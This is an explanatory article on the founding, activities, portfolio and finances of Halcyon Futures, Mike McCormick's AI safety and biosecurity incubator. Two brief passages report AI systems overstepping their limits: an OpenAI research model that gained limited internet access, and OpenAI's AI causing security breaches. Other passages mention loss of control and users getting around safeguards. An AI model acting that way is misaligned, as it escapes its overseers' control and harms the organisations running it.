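# Halcyon Futures: its founding by Mike McCormick and its history

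## Who is Mike McCormick, and why did McCormick start Halcyon Futures?

Halcyon Futures is a US nonprofit that helps experienced people start organisations working on AI safety, AI security and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). Mike McCormick, a former partner at a San Francisco venture capital firm, founded it in 2023 and runs it. He later added a venture fund, Halcyon Ventures, and uses the name "Halcyon" for both. The nonprofit also funds research alongside much larger bodies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists it as a backer of the Alignment Project, a funding programme that opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million.

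AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse or loss of human control. AI security is work to protect AI systems from theft and attack, and to protect society from attacks that use AI. An incubator helps founders start new organisations with money, advice and introductions. McCormick previously worked in venture capital, which is investment in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, spreads it over a few dozen startups and depends on the handful that grow very large. A charitable incubator can support work that will never earn a return.

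### A career in venture capital

Most of what McCormick has said publicly about his motives comes from one interview, *Mike McCormick* (Shaughnessy, 2025), a 100-minute episode of The Delphi Podcast posted on 9 October 2025. The host, Tommy Shaughnessy, is a founding partner of the investment firm Delphi Ventures. McCormick was talking to a friendly fellow investor about decisions he had made some three years earlier, and the interview ends with an invitation to listeners to get in touch.

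McCormick told Shaughnessy that he went to university in Washington expecting to work in policy, but found startups more fun. He moved to San Francisco and worked on a couple of them around 2011 and 2012. He then founded a venture firm to work on a dozen or more companies at once, and ran it for two or three years. After that he joined GreatPoint Ventures (GPV), a much bigger firm, where he was a partner until 2022.

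Other profiles support this outline, but they identify the small firm as Rubicon Venture Capital and differ on who founded it. The Org's *Mike McCormick*, an undated biography from a directory of company staff, says he co-founded it. Zonebourse's *Mike McCormick* calls him its founder and dates his time there as a principal to 2014–2016. Waveup's *Rubicon Venture Capital* instead credits Joshua Siegel and Andrew Romans with co-founding the firm in 2012 and lists them as general partners, a title that normally ranks above principal. NFX's *Mike McCormick* lists him at Rubicon as both an intern and "Co-Founder and Principal". Most likely, McCormick joined early and helped build a firm that other people led, so "I founded a VC firm" somewhat overstates his role.

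The podcast version also leaves out McCormick's job as a principal at Comet Labs, between Rubicon and GPV. The Org describes Comet Labs as a venture firm focused on AI and robotics, and Zonebourse puts him there from 2016 to 2017. The job was probably omitted for brevity. It fits the story, since McCormick dates his preoccupation with AI to "2016, 2017".

At GPV, McCormick invested in healthcare, financial technology, business software and online marketplaces. According to an undated online CV, *Mike Mccormick*, he led an investment round in Sirona Medical, which makes software for radiologists. The CV lists his move from partner to venture partner in 2022 and gives no end date for the later role. A venture partner usually has a looser, part-time tie to a firm. In the interview, McCormick says "I left the firm", which is true of his main job, but he seems to have kept a connection.

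### Grantmaking first, then an organisation

McCormick told Shaughnessy that after GPV he started making grants in AI security, AI safety and biosecurity, "and that led me to start Halcyon". Sources disagree about when Halcyon began. *Mike Mccormick* lists him as its founder and chief executive from 2022. McCormick's own biography, in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, reads "In 2023 I founded Halcyon", and in October 2025 he told Shaughnessy that it had started two years earlier.

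Part of the confusion may come from a sentence in MATS's *Mike McCormick*, a short biography on the site of a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. It states that McCormick has focused on grants, investments and incubating new projects since 2022. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, has nearly the same sentence, but about Halcyon Futures rather than McCormick.

The best evidence from the time is a December 2022 Marginal Revolution post, *Emergent Ventures, 23rd cohort* (2022), which announced a grant to McCormick "to see if the Emergent Ventures model can be scaled". Emergent Ventures is the economist Tyler Cowen's programme of grants to individuals with unusual projects. The entry places McCormick in "San Francisco and venture capital" and mentions no organisation, although the same list names another winner's new nonprofit. McCormick was apparently still testing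 a way of giving money away at the end of 2022. The entry confirms his interest in grantmaking but doesn't mention AI, so the evidence for his interest in AI safety is his own later account.

The grantmaking is best dated to 2022 and the organisation to 2023. The 2024 tax filing behind Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc* fits either date, since it only shows a corporation with full-time staff by that year.

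### Why leave venture capital?

The first reason McCormick gives is that by 2022 he had come to think it entirely possible that someone would build superhuman AI within his lifetime, and that this would be "the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity times 100". He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" loosely, for AI that matches or exceeds people across most work. This was before ChatGPT. He recalls that investors around him were thinking about better accounting software and radiology tools, and that few asked what superhuman AI would do to society as a whole.

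COVID made that belief feel urgent. McCormick argues that people are strongly biased towards expecting the near future to resemble the present, and that the pandemic showed how wrong this expectation can be. That is a reason to take sudden change seriously, though it is not evidence about when AI will cause any. About a year into the pandemic, while still an investor, he remarked to a friend who makes very large biosecurity grants that the world must finally be preparing properly for the next one. The friend told him he was naive, because everyone was sick of the subject and it had become a party-political fight. McCormick had assumed that societies build a technology, watch it break and then fix it. He is now less sure that a small AI disaster would prompt anyone to fix anything, which strengthens the case for building defences beforehand.

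At GPV, as at most venture firms, an investment committee of partners had to approve each deal. McCormick estimates that a fifth of the work on a deal was persuading the company's chief executive and the rest was persuading the committee, and that unusual ideas were harder to get approved. He says only "a few things" he proposed failed to get through, and he doesn't name them. GPV did invest in AI, so the committee seems more like a frustration than the reason he left.

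McCormick also had a larger objection, to venture capital itself. He says anyone trying to solve a global problem would also want to influence policy, pay for research, fund nonprofits and support public communication, and a fund that must return money to its investors can do little of that. This best explains why he began with a nonprofit and added a fund only later, since he could have solved the problem with the committee by starting his own fund.

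McCormick acknowledges that ambition was one of his motives. In 2022 he had to choose between leaving GPV and committing to it for years to rise to a senior managing role. He says that if he had stayed, he would have been the most junior partner with the least credibility, and he wanted something he could shape himself.

McCormick gave his last reason at the end of the interview, saying that his decision to start Halcyon was "much more about talent than money". He reasoned that good founders and executives know how to raise money and recruit, so a field that attracts them will also get funding and staff. He thought AI safety was failing to attract them. The field had grown largely out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and the related "rationalist" community in Berkeley. A forty-year-old who had run a large company might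 go to a conference, find that the other guests were "like 23 years old" and a little odd, and lose interest. Halcyon was meant to give such people a place to meet peers, which McCormick had wanted himself when he was deciding whether to leave GPV.

If senior talent is the scarce input, as McCormick claims, introductions should matter more than grants. He says they do, and that most of the people Halcyon works with have received no grant from it, often because they are already well off. His evidence for the scarcity of senior talent is a set of success stories. These show that some experienced founders wanted this kind of help, but not how many would have made the move without it, or whether the field was shorter of leaders than of researchers or money.

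### The risks McCormick has in mind

McCormick worries about both present and speculative dangers from AI. Authoritarian governments could use it to watch every citizen and lock in their own power. Malicious people could use it to make a biological weapon or a pandemic virus. AI is already giving attackers more ways into the computer systems of governments and companies. The most speculative danger is loss of control, where a system much more intelligent than people escapes their oversight. McCormick associates that worry with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and adds that people can take the other dangers seriously without accepting it. He also worries that jobs will disappear faster than people can adapt, although he expects them to adapt in the long run, but Halcyon concentrates on security and resilience. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes the projects that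 Halcyon wants fellows to work on under three headings that largely match these concerns: AI safety and alignment, biosecurity, and critical cybersecurity.

His answer to these dangers is "defence in depth", a security term for stacking several imperfect barriers. For a biological weapon, the first barrier is the training data, since developers of biological models can leave out information about viruses. The next is further training, along with testers who try to get dangerous answers from the model before release. The third is detecting users who get around the safeguards. The last barriers, which don't involve AI, are vaccines or antiviral drugs that laboratories can develop quickly, and stockpiles of masks.

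McCormick told Shaughnessy that models already on release made it easier for "a relative amateur" to do something like create a pandemic virus, citing OpenAI and Anthropic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same question, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing a core set of biology tasks. Those models came out only months before the interview, so the result counts against the claim as he worded it. It does not show that the help was worthless or how much later models would help.

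Minutes after making the claim, McCormick retreated to a weaker one, saying it is "definitely not that easy" for anyone with a laptop, but that a more scientifically competent person might find the models useful. That version has held up better. In an interview recorded in January 2026, Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed Anthropic research in which PhD-level biologists did meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and the effect grew with each generation of models. Anthropic's classifications have moved in the same direction. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as reaching its lower threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and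 Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). These classifications are the company's precautionary judgements and do not measure what an amateur can do in a lab. McCormick was probably early in the claim about amateurs, but right that the models were becoming more useful for weapons work.

### Between acceleration and a pause

McCormick calls both extremes in the debate over how fast AI should advance "a little crazy". He places the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks at one extreme, saying they want to build as quickly as possible, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, at the other. He has plenty of sympathy for the first camp's optimism about technology and its fear of China, and says he is no Luddite. His preferred label is "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the particular technologies that make people safer. The term comes from an essay by Vitalik Buterin,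 a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

McCormick argues against a pause on practical grounds. He grants that it might give the world time to prepare, but he says Congress would not pass one. Even if it did, he asks, "how are you gonna get China to pause?"

In autumn 2026 two leading American companies paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. So the race is less rigid than McCormick suggested when he described the labs as "locked" in it.

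Neither case resolves McCormick's question about China, though. A company that stops its own training run needs nobody's agreement and can restart whenever it likes. It also loses little by stopping for a few weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled Anthropic's delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A pause long enough to matter would require rival governments to hold back together and have some way of checking on each other. McCormick's forecast about American politics has done well so far. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn warnings into action. In the same month, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to beat China, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Trump's Uninformed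 Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future*. Even if a pause isn't feasible now, it could become feasible later, and some advocates of a halt ask first for the ability to stop, to be used if the political will appears.

McCormick uses a grid to work around the disagreement. At a retreat with about twenty leaders from AI and AI security, the organisers drew a two-by-two grid on the floor. One axis ran from slowing AI down to speeding it up, the other from centralising it to decentralising it, and each guest had to stand where they thought the world should be. Every square has an obvious drawback. If one country slows down, a dictatorship may take the lead, but going faster leaves less time to prepare. A single owner of superintelligence could become a tyrant, while giving everyone a free and unrestricted model could bring chaos. McCormick says his own position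 on the grid changes. On centralisation, he leans towards a middle position, a stable balance among perhaps five or ten developers, which he compares to nuclear security.

McCormick uses the grid to choose projects, backing those that people would want wherever they stand on it. Masks and vaccines pass this test easily, but some of Halcyon's other interests pass less easily. He says that safety and security are "prerequisites to deployment", and he praises an insurer in the portfolio because its policies remove friction when companies sell AI agents to large customers. Someone in the "slow down" half of the grid might want to keep that friction. When Shaughnessy suggested that this half was out of the question, McCormick roughly agreed, so in practice the projects only have to appeal to people in the other half.

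Near the end of the interview, McCormick guessed how people at Anthropic or OpenAI would rate the risk of AGI going terribly wrong. If you asked thirty random people from either office, he said, their answers would vary a lot, but a typical one might be "I don't know, 20% chance" of catastrophic consequences for society in the next decade. Shaughnessy added that he had heard roughly the same number at an Anthropic happy hour, though neither figure came from a survey. The episode's list of topics shortens this to "20% catastrophic risk", which reads like McCormick's own forecast, but he gave no probability of his own. He also did not define "catastrophic" or equate it with human extinction.

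He used the figure to argue for more spending on AI safety. If astronomers put the chance of an asteroid strike at 10 or 20%, governments would spend enormous sums to prevent it, whereas by his estimate the world spends less than a hundredth as much on reducing AI risk as on making AI more capable. The comparison makes his figure seem better founded than it is, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and AI researchers have no comparable method. But he concludes only that more money and talent should go into safety at the margin, which would hold even if the figure were much lower. Earlier in the conversation he said that even a 5% chance of current methods producing AGI within 25 years would justify getting to work. His argument depends more on whether the extra money and talent would reduce the danger, and McCormick offers the organisations Halcyon has helped to start as evidence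 that they would.

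## What does Halcyon do, and how has it grown?

In October 2025, McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organisations in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. Some are companies, and others are nonprofits that do research, policy work or public communication. He says he doesn't mind which kind a founder chooses, as long as the project is ambitious and would make the world more secure.

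### How a founder moves through Halcyon

The nonprofit looks for people who have founded a large company, run a big team or held a senior post in government or academia. McCormick says a typical recruit is worried about AI but hasn't decided whether to start a company, start a nonprofit or take a few months off to think. Halcyon advises these people on changing careers and sometimes gives them a career transition grant, so they have time to leave a job and work out what to do next. Once they have a project, Halcyon can make a founding grant or investment and introduce them to larger backers. Granted AI, the funding directory, also lists co-founder introductions, board seats and help with operations among the support Halcyon provides.

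Halcyon has no fixed timetable. McCormick calls the process "totally bespoke" and says Halcyon gets to know founders on the nonprofit side for more than a year before it invests in them. Few venture investors have that long, and he complains about founders who arrive with several offers and give him 48 hours to decide.

Many of the introductions happen at retreats. McCormick thinks people copy those they respect, so an accomplished executive is unlikely to be "the first weirdo to jump in the pool". At a retreat or a Halcyon dinner, that executive might meet a founder who sold a company to Google for half a billion dollars, or a billionaire who now gives money to the field. The method depends on impressive guests, so Halcyon's main asset is its standing with senior people.

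McCormick applies two tests to founders who want investment. The first is whether they are unusually well suited to the idea, since he assumes 25 other people have had it too. One company in the portfolio, still unnamed in October 2025, plans to build very large computing centres that can withstand attacks by foreign states. He preferred its founders, who roughly fit the description of long-serving leaders in US intelligence, to a 25-year-old former Google product manager with the same plan.

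The second test is whether founders care about the problem or only about building a valuable company. McCormick looks for people who have given up money or an easy path to a prestigious career. He also likes founders who take an interest in how their company is governed, for example by making it a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. He admits that good founders can fake a sense of mission, and that his final judgement is often "just like the vibe". He lost trust in one founder who said every week, for about six weeks, that the investment round would close the following week.

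### Goodfire

McCormick's fullest example is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an output. Its tools look for patterns of activity in a model that correspond to particular concepts, and let users strengthen or weaken them. A 2025 Contrary Research profile describes a demonstration in which Goodfire suppressed a model's concepts of celebrity. The model then called Brad Pitt "a human who designs and creates things". The hope is that developers could use similar methods to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

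According to McCormick, Eric Ho was running a recruiting company called RippleMatch when he began to worry about AI. Halcyon offered career transition grants to Ho and the colleague who led AI at RippleMatch. Ho talked to his board and left. Halcyon then held a retreat where the pair met leading AI researchers and other entrepreneurs, and they came across interpretability. They started Goodfire. Halcyon invested in its seed round (the first substantial sale of shares in a startup), and much larger investors followed.

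McCormick doesn't name the colleague, but it was almost certainly Dan Balsam. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes Balsam as RippleMatch's founding engineer, who led its machine learning team before becoming Goodfire's chief technology officer. It also describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, which fits McCormick's governance preferences.

Ho's writing from the time supports the part about his motives. In *Some for profit AI alignment org ideas*, Ho (2023) wrote that he had left RippleMatch that year because he was "concerned about catastrophic risk from AI". The post, which he calls a brain dump, lists possible businesses, including software for testing AI models, services that attack a model to find its weaknesses, and auditing. So in December 2023 Ho had left his job but was still choosing what to build, which is the stage a career transition grant is meant for.

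Contrary Research gives a different account of what happened next, in which Balsam took time off to catch up on AI research, then approached Ho with the idea that a startup could take that research further. The third founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded the interpretability team at Google's DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 and joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. McGrath had written a document that matched much of what Ho and Balsam believed, and the three founded Goodfire in June 2024.

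McCormick's version doesn't mention McGrath, who supplied the research expertise that the other two lacked. They may have met him through Halcyon, but Contrary Research credits the document and doesn't mention a retreat. Other organisations also helped. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) says the company spent months in a windowless room at South Park Commons. The investment firm Work-Bench, in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* (2026), says it had known Ho for more than eight years and had already backed him at RippleMatch.

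Goodfire's funding announcements don't show how much Halcyon contributed. The company raised $7 million in August 2024, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that it raised $50 million more in April 2025 from a group led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. It raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. None of the three announcements names Halcyon, but each mentions other investors without naming them, so Halcyon could well have invested in the first round, as McCormick says. He dates the venture fund to 2025, though, so the money for an investment in August 2024 probably came from the nonprofit or from McCormick himself.

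Halcyon probably made it easier for two people to leave good jobs when they were unsure what to do. It is harder to show that Goodfire would not exist without Halcyon, because Ho had already founded a company that raised about $80 million, and he had a loyal investor and his own strong reason to leave.

Goodfire became much more prominent in the second half of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations over the summer between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*, relayed the report on 16 November. The price under discussion for Goodfire was at least four times its February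 valuation.

This is better evidence of Goodfire's relevance to safety than its funding rounds, because a leading developer turned to Goodfire after the developer's own models misbehaved. But it doesn't show that Goodfire's tools could explain the breaches. A sale would also have put an independent supplier of safety tools under one AI company's control, making it unclear whether rivals such as Anthropic could still use them.

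### Insurance for AI agents

McCormick's second example, for which he is the only source, is the AI Underwriting Company. Halcyon gave a career transition grant to the company's founder, Rune Kvist (spelled "Runa Cavist" in the podcast's transcript), who was deciding what to do next and had been experimenting with insurance. Halcyon later invested in the company, as did the investor Nat Friedman and the venture firm Emergence.

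The company's customers are startups that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A large corporation may hesitate to buy an agent because the agent could leak data, or provoke a lawsuit by telling a customer something false about company policy. The startup can sell its agent with an insurance policy that covers such losses. To price the policy, the insurer has to measure how risky the agent is. It can then charge less for safer agents or require agents to meet a standard, which gives startups a financial reason to care about safety.

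McCormick compares this to cars, saying that insurers got manufacturers to fit seat belts. That gives insurers too much credit, because regulation was responsible for much of the change in the United States, where a federal standard required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Car insurers also had records of many thousands of crashes. Insurers of AI agents may soon have similar records for data leaks and misleading chatbots, but they will have none for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, and no insurer could pay for the damage. Insurance seems a promising way to reduce everyday AI failures, but a much weaker one against the catastrophes that led McCormick to start Halcyon.

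### From 2023 to late 2026

Ho and Balsam left RippleMatch in 2023, Halcyon's first year, so their grants were probably among its first. By October 2025, McCormick was describing many nonprofits as well as companies, but he didn't name any of the nonprofits in the interview.

The venture fund started in 2025, according to McCormick's online CV. McCormick expected some large companies to "solve a big chunk of these problems", and he wanted to back them. The fund benefits from relationships the nonprofit had already built with AI developers, lawmakers and potential customers. In October 2025 McCormick estimated that a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had come from the nonprofit's work on career changes. The others were startups already raising their first or second round.

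Also in 2025, Halcyon Futures joined the backers of the Alignment Project. The programme has since announced its first 60 grants, and UK AISI puts total support from all backers at £27 million.

Asymmetric Security, a British cybersecurity startup, raised $4.2 million in January 2026. Halcyon's investment in the round probably came from its fund, Halcyon Ventures, which Tech.eu (2026) lists as a participant. Tech.eu puts the round at €3.6 million and, as of August 2026, listed no other European investment by the fund. Both figures cover the whole round, so they don't show how much Halcyon invested. Founder Lodge's profile of Halcyon Futures makes the $4.2 million look like money Halcyon raised for itself.

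Fundable, another investment directory, has an undated entry listing one investment by Halcyon Futures, in the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The entry wrongly calls Halcyon Futures a venture capital firm and probably gives the wrong location, Santa Monica, so the investment needs better confirmation.

Halcyon also took on a training role in 2026, when McCormick and his colleague Ross Matican offered a stream at MATS, the fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. A stream is a group of fellows who work with particular mentors. MATS gives examples of projects in each of the three focus areas:

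- **AI safety and alignment:** interpretability, ways for people to supervise AI on work too large or difficult for them to check directly, and methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy.
- **Biosecurity:** screening orders for synthetic DNA, searching environmental samples for new pathogens, and disinfecting air with far-ultraviolet light.
- **Critical cybersecurity:** protecting the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), securing essential infrastructure, and monitoring large computing clusters.

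Fellows on these projects choose their own direction and can arrive with rough ideas, but the mentors expect them to build something. The mentors also want generalists for the stream with at least five years of experience in fields such as recruiting, whose priority is to go through thousands of people in Halcyon's contact database and match them with portfolio companies and other urgent work. This fits McCormick's belief that talent is the main shortage. Halcyon began by persuading a few senior people to become founders, and it now also needs to find staff for the organizations they founded.

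### Which organisations did Halcyon start, fund or invest in?

Lists of Halcyon's "portfolio" include both organisations it helped create and companies in which it or McCormick bought shares. The table separates the two groups as far as the evidence allows.

| Organisation | Halcyon's likely role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Career grants to two founders, a retreat and a seed investment | McCormick's account; Goodfire's funding announcements don't name Halcyon |
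| AI Underwriting Company | Career grant to the founder, then an investment | McCormick's account |
| Asymmetric Security | Investment by the fund | Tech.eu; Founder Lodge attributes it to the nonprofit |
| Red Queen Bio | Investment | Fundable only |
| Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs, Musubi | Investments by the fund or earlier ones by McCormick | McCormick's online CV |
| Transluce, Fathom, Andon Labs, Archia | Unclear | Granted AI only |

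The CV lists investments from the fund "and previous investments" without distinguishing them, so some of those companies may have no connection to Halcyon beyond a shared investor.

Granted AI lists Transluce and Fathom in the venture fund's portfolio, but both are nonprofits and have no shares to sell. If the connection is real, Halcyon more likely incubated them or gave them money. Public accounts of how founders went through Halcyon's nonprofit exist only for Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company, and both come mainly from McCormick.

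### What do the growth figures measure?

McCormick's later biography on Founder Lodge gives higher totals than the October 2025 figures, with more than 20 organisations and more than $300 million in follow-on funding, money an organisation raises from others after its first backer. The biography is undated but was online by about May 2026. Granted AI puts follow-on funding at over $350 million for 20 organisations, and also lists more than 100 people advised on career changes and at least 13 companies in the fund. All three sources cover about two years, so their figures can't show how fast Halcyon grew from year to year.

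McCormick said that Halcyon "started" the 16 organisations, while his biography says it "helped founders launch" the later total. Help could mean anything from a useful introduction to a year of advice, two grants and an investment, as at Goodfire. Without a list of the organisations and what Halcyon did for each, readers can't tell how much help is typical.

A few large rounds could also account for much of the money. Goodfire had raised $57 million by October 2025, which would be nearly a quarter of the total McCormick reported that month. Its next round alone would have lifted that total to about $400 million, with Goodfire making up just over half. Both of the later published totals are lower, probably because they were compiled before February 2026 or leave some rounds out.

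Halcyon's contribution is harder to measure because it looks for founders with a record of success, whom investors like to fund anyway. When Shaughnessy asked why these founders didn't just raise $20 million from a big venture firm, McCormick replied, "They could, some of them do". They would surely have raised some of the quarter of a billion dollars without Halcyon, though perhaps for companies unrelated to safety.

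Even the money Halcyon did help raise is a poor measure of progress on safety. Venture investors fund companies they expect to profit from, and a company can become very valuable without making AI much less dangerous. Goodfire uses its $150 million to steer models with interpretability, but also to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model, which is worthwhile work.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, described the underlying problem in a comment on Ho's post. A company might set out to test the most advanced models because they are the riskiest, then find that only a few developers build them. Many more customers would pay for tests of ordinary systems, so the company would gradually shift to that work, and could easily justify each step as necessary for growth. Hobbhahn concluded that profitable safety work is possible but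 hard, and that founders should accept money only from investors who share their aim. McCormick wants Halcyon to be that kind of investor, but later investors usually own more of a growing company and have more influence over it, so an early backer with a small stake can offer only limited protection.

There is still a reasonable case for counting organisations and dollars, because most of Halcyon's projects are at most three years old and research or policy work can take longer than that to show results. An organisation also has to survive before it can reduce any risk, and outside investors who put in their own money have at least judged that it might survive. Ho argued in his post that companies can grow beyond what donors are willing to fund, which would bring new money into safety work instead of dividing up the existing supply.

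*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from another funder, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, also describes a shortage of organisations. It predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. If that is right, 20 new organisations would be valuable even if several failed. The number of organisations would also matter more than the funding total, because money would no longer be the main constraint.

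No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of Halcyon. MATS and UK AISI have been willing to work with it, which suggests that people in the field take it seriously, but neither has assessed its results. MATS is also not fully independent of Halcyon, since Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, lists himself as an adviser to Halcyon Futures.

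## What is Halcyon's legal form, who runs it, and where does its money go?

Halcyon Futures files its tax returns as Halcyon Futures Inc, a nonprofit corporation in Santa Monica, California (EIN 93-3537739). Most other information about Halcyon comes from McCormick or from short profiles. The returns are also self-reported, but an officer must sign them under penalty of perjury. Two commercial sites, Grantable and Lucidodata, have extracted figures from the 2023 and 2024 returns, but they disagree on one important number.

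### Public charity or private foundation?

US law divides charities into public charities, which usually draw on a broad range of donors, and private foundations, which usually depend on one person, family or company. Public charities of Halcyon's size file Form 990 each year, and private foundations file Form 990-PF. Grantable calls Halcyon's 2024 return a 990-PF in some places and a 990 in others.

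Halcyon is almost certainly a public charity. Lucidodata takes its pay figures from Schedule J, an attachment for highly paid staff that goes with Form 990, not with the 990-PF that private foundations file. Grantable also leaves blank the figures for how much a private foundation had to distribute and how much it did. It lists net investment income, as an entry for a foundation may, but it gives the same figure for Halcyon House, an unrelated public charity in Washington. The "990-PF" label is probably boilerplate.

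The distinction between public charities and private foundations matters because Halcyon gives money to individuals, backs young companies and has a chief executive who runs an investment fund. A private foundation generally needs the IRS to approve its selection process before it gives individuals grants for study or similar purposes. It can owe tax on very risky investments unless they directly serve its charitable purpose. In most cases, it also can't buy from, sell to or lend to its insiders, even at a fair price. A public charity has more freedom in all three areas, as long as the work is charitable and the terms are fair. Private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. For Halcyon, though, that would have been at most about $170,000 in 2024, a tenth of what it spent.

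Halcyon may later have to prove that it qualifies as a public charity. A new charity can count as one for its first five years if it reasonably expects broad support. After that, it usually has to show that about a third of its money comes from the public, and most of a very large gift from one person doesn't count towards that third. For a charity that began in 2023, the test would first apply in 2028.

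Neither site gives the date the IRS recognised Halcyon's exemption. Halcyon must provide its exemption application and its last three returns to anyone who asks. The 2025 return will be the first to cover a year in which the venture fund existed. If Halcyon uses the calendar year, that return was due by mid-November 2026, though the IRS often takes months to publish returns.

### Staff, board and advisers

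The 2024 return names four people. McCormick, the chief executive, worked 40 hours a week and earned $283,181. Shelby Summerfield, the head of operations, also worked full time and earned $153,662. Max Henderson, the secretary, and Kellie Liket, a director, each worked about an hour a week without pay.

Lucidodata gives higher totals of $306,214 for McCormick and about $172,000 for Summerfield, because it adds benefits to salary. The benefits it itemises fall short of the difference by about 5% of salary in both cases, and the remainder looks like a retirement contribution. McCormick's total is between the 75th and 90th percentiles for chief executives of similar charities in California. It equals 18% of Halcyon's expenses, against a median of 15% for such charities. That is good pay for a small nonprofit, but probably less than a partner earns at a venture firm with more than $1 billion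 under management.

Halcyon paid McCormick, its chief executive, $71,000 in 2023, about a quarter of what it paid him in 2024. The simplest explanation is that he joined the payroll in the autumn, though he may have started on a lower salary. The low figure is evidence that Halcyon began operating as an organisation in 2023.

If McCormick also sits on the board, as founders usually do, the board had three members in 2024. In that case, Henderson and Liket were the only members not paid by Halcyon who could approve a deal involving him. An hour a week is normal for an unpaid board member, but it leaves little time to examine complicated transactions.

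Ross Matican, McCormick's colleague on the MATS stream in 2026, doesn't appear in the 2024 return, but this doesn't show when he joined, because a return lists only officers, directors and the best-paid staff. MATS's *Ross Matican*, an undated profile, gives his title as "Investor & Grantmaker" and says he works on investments and new organisations in cyber defence, biosecurity, and the verification and control of advanced AI. He began his career as a technology reporter at The Information, and has also worked at Bessemer Venture Partners, a large venture firm, and founded Tailwinds, a marketing consultancy for AI startups. His title covers both halves of Halcyon, so he may be choosing both grants and investments.

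Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, is an outside adviser to Halcyon. He also advises Catalyze Impact and several other organisations in the field. His list of current roles is undated, and he doesn't say what his work for Halcyon involves or whether it is paid.

### Do the accounts add up?

The table shows Grantable's figures for both years, with the surplus calculated as revenue minus expenses.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
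|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,567,280 | $2,116,383 |
| Expenses | $141,458 | $1,706,677 |
| Surplus | $3,425,822 | $409,706 |
| Total assets at year end | $3,440,099 | $3,348,422 |

Halcyon's two surpluses add up to about $3.84 million. Its assets should be at least that large, but at the end of 2024 they were about $490,000 lower. A fall in the value of its investments could explain the gap, because such losses don't count as expenses until the charity sells, but the loss would have to equal about a seventh of everything Halcyon owned. Spending can't explain the gap, because the surpluses already account for it. Debts would make the gap larger, since a charity's assets equal its savings plus whatever it owes.

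Lucidodata's second discrepancy is in how much revenue fell in 2024. Both Lucidodata and Grantable report revenue of $2.1 million that year, but Lucidodata calculates a 1% drop from 2023, while Grantable's figures give a 41% drop. Lucidodata's calculation implies 2023 revenue of about $2.14 million, which is $1.43 million less than Grantable reports.

One ordinary correction would explain both problems. Suppose a donor gave Halcyon $1.43 million in 2023 on conditions it hadn't yet met, and Halcyon at first recorded the gift as revenue. Accounting rules would treat the money as a liability until Halcyon met the conditions. Correcting the error would reduce its 2023 revenue to $2.14 million but leave its assets unchanged, because it still had the cash. By the end of 2024 it would have saved about $2.4 million, and the other $0.9 million of its assets would be money it had not yet earned. All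 the figures in the table would then fit, except the original 2023 revenue and the surplus calculated from it.

A restatement could therefore explain the discrepancy, but Halcyon may not have made one. Lucidodata could have the wrong figure for 2023. The balance sheet in the full 2024 return should show which explanation is right, because it gives liabilities at the start and end of the year. On the figures available so far, Halcyon appears to have taken in between $4.3 million and $5.7 million in its first two years and spent about $1.8 million. Its assets at the end of 2024 would have covered roughly two more years of spending at the 2024 rate.

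### Where the money went

Grantable lists three grants for 2024, each for "general support":

- $100,000 to the Center for New Data in Atlanta
- $65,000 to Clarity AI Research in Sacramento
- $20,000 to Manifold for Charity in San Francisco

They total $185,000, about 11% of expenses. Pay and benefits for McCormick and Summerfield made up another 28%. Neither site breaks down the rest, which is slightly more than $1 million.

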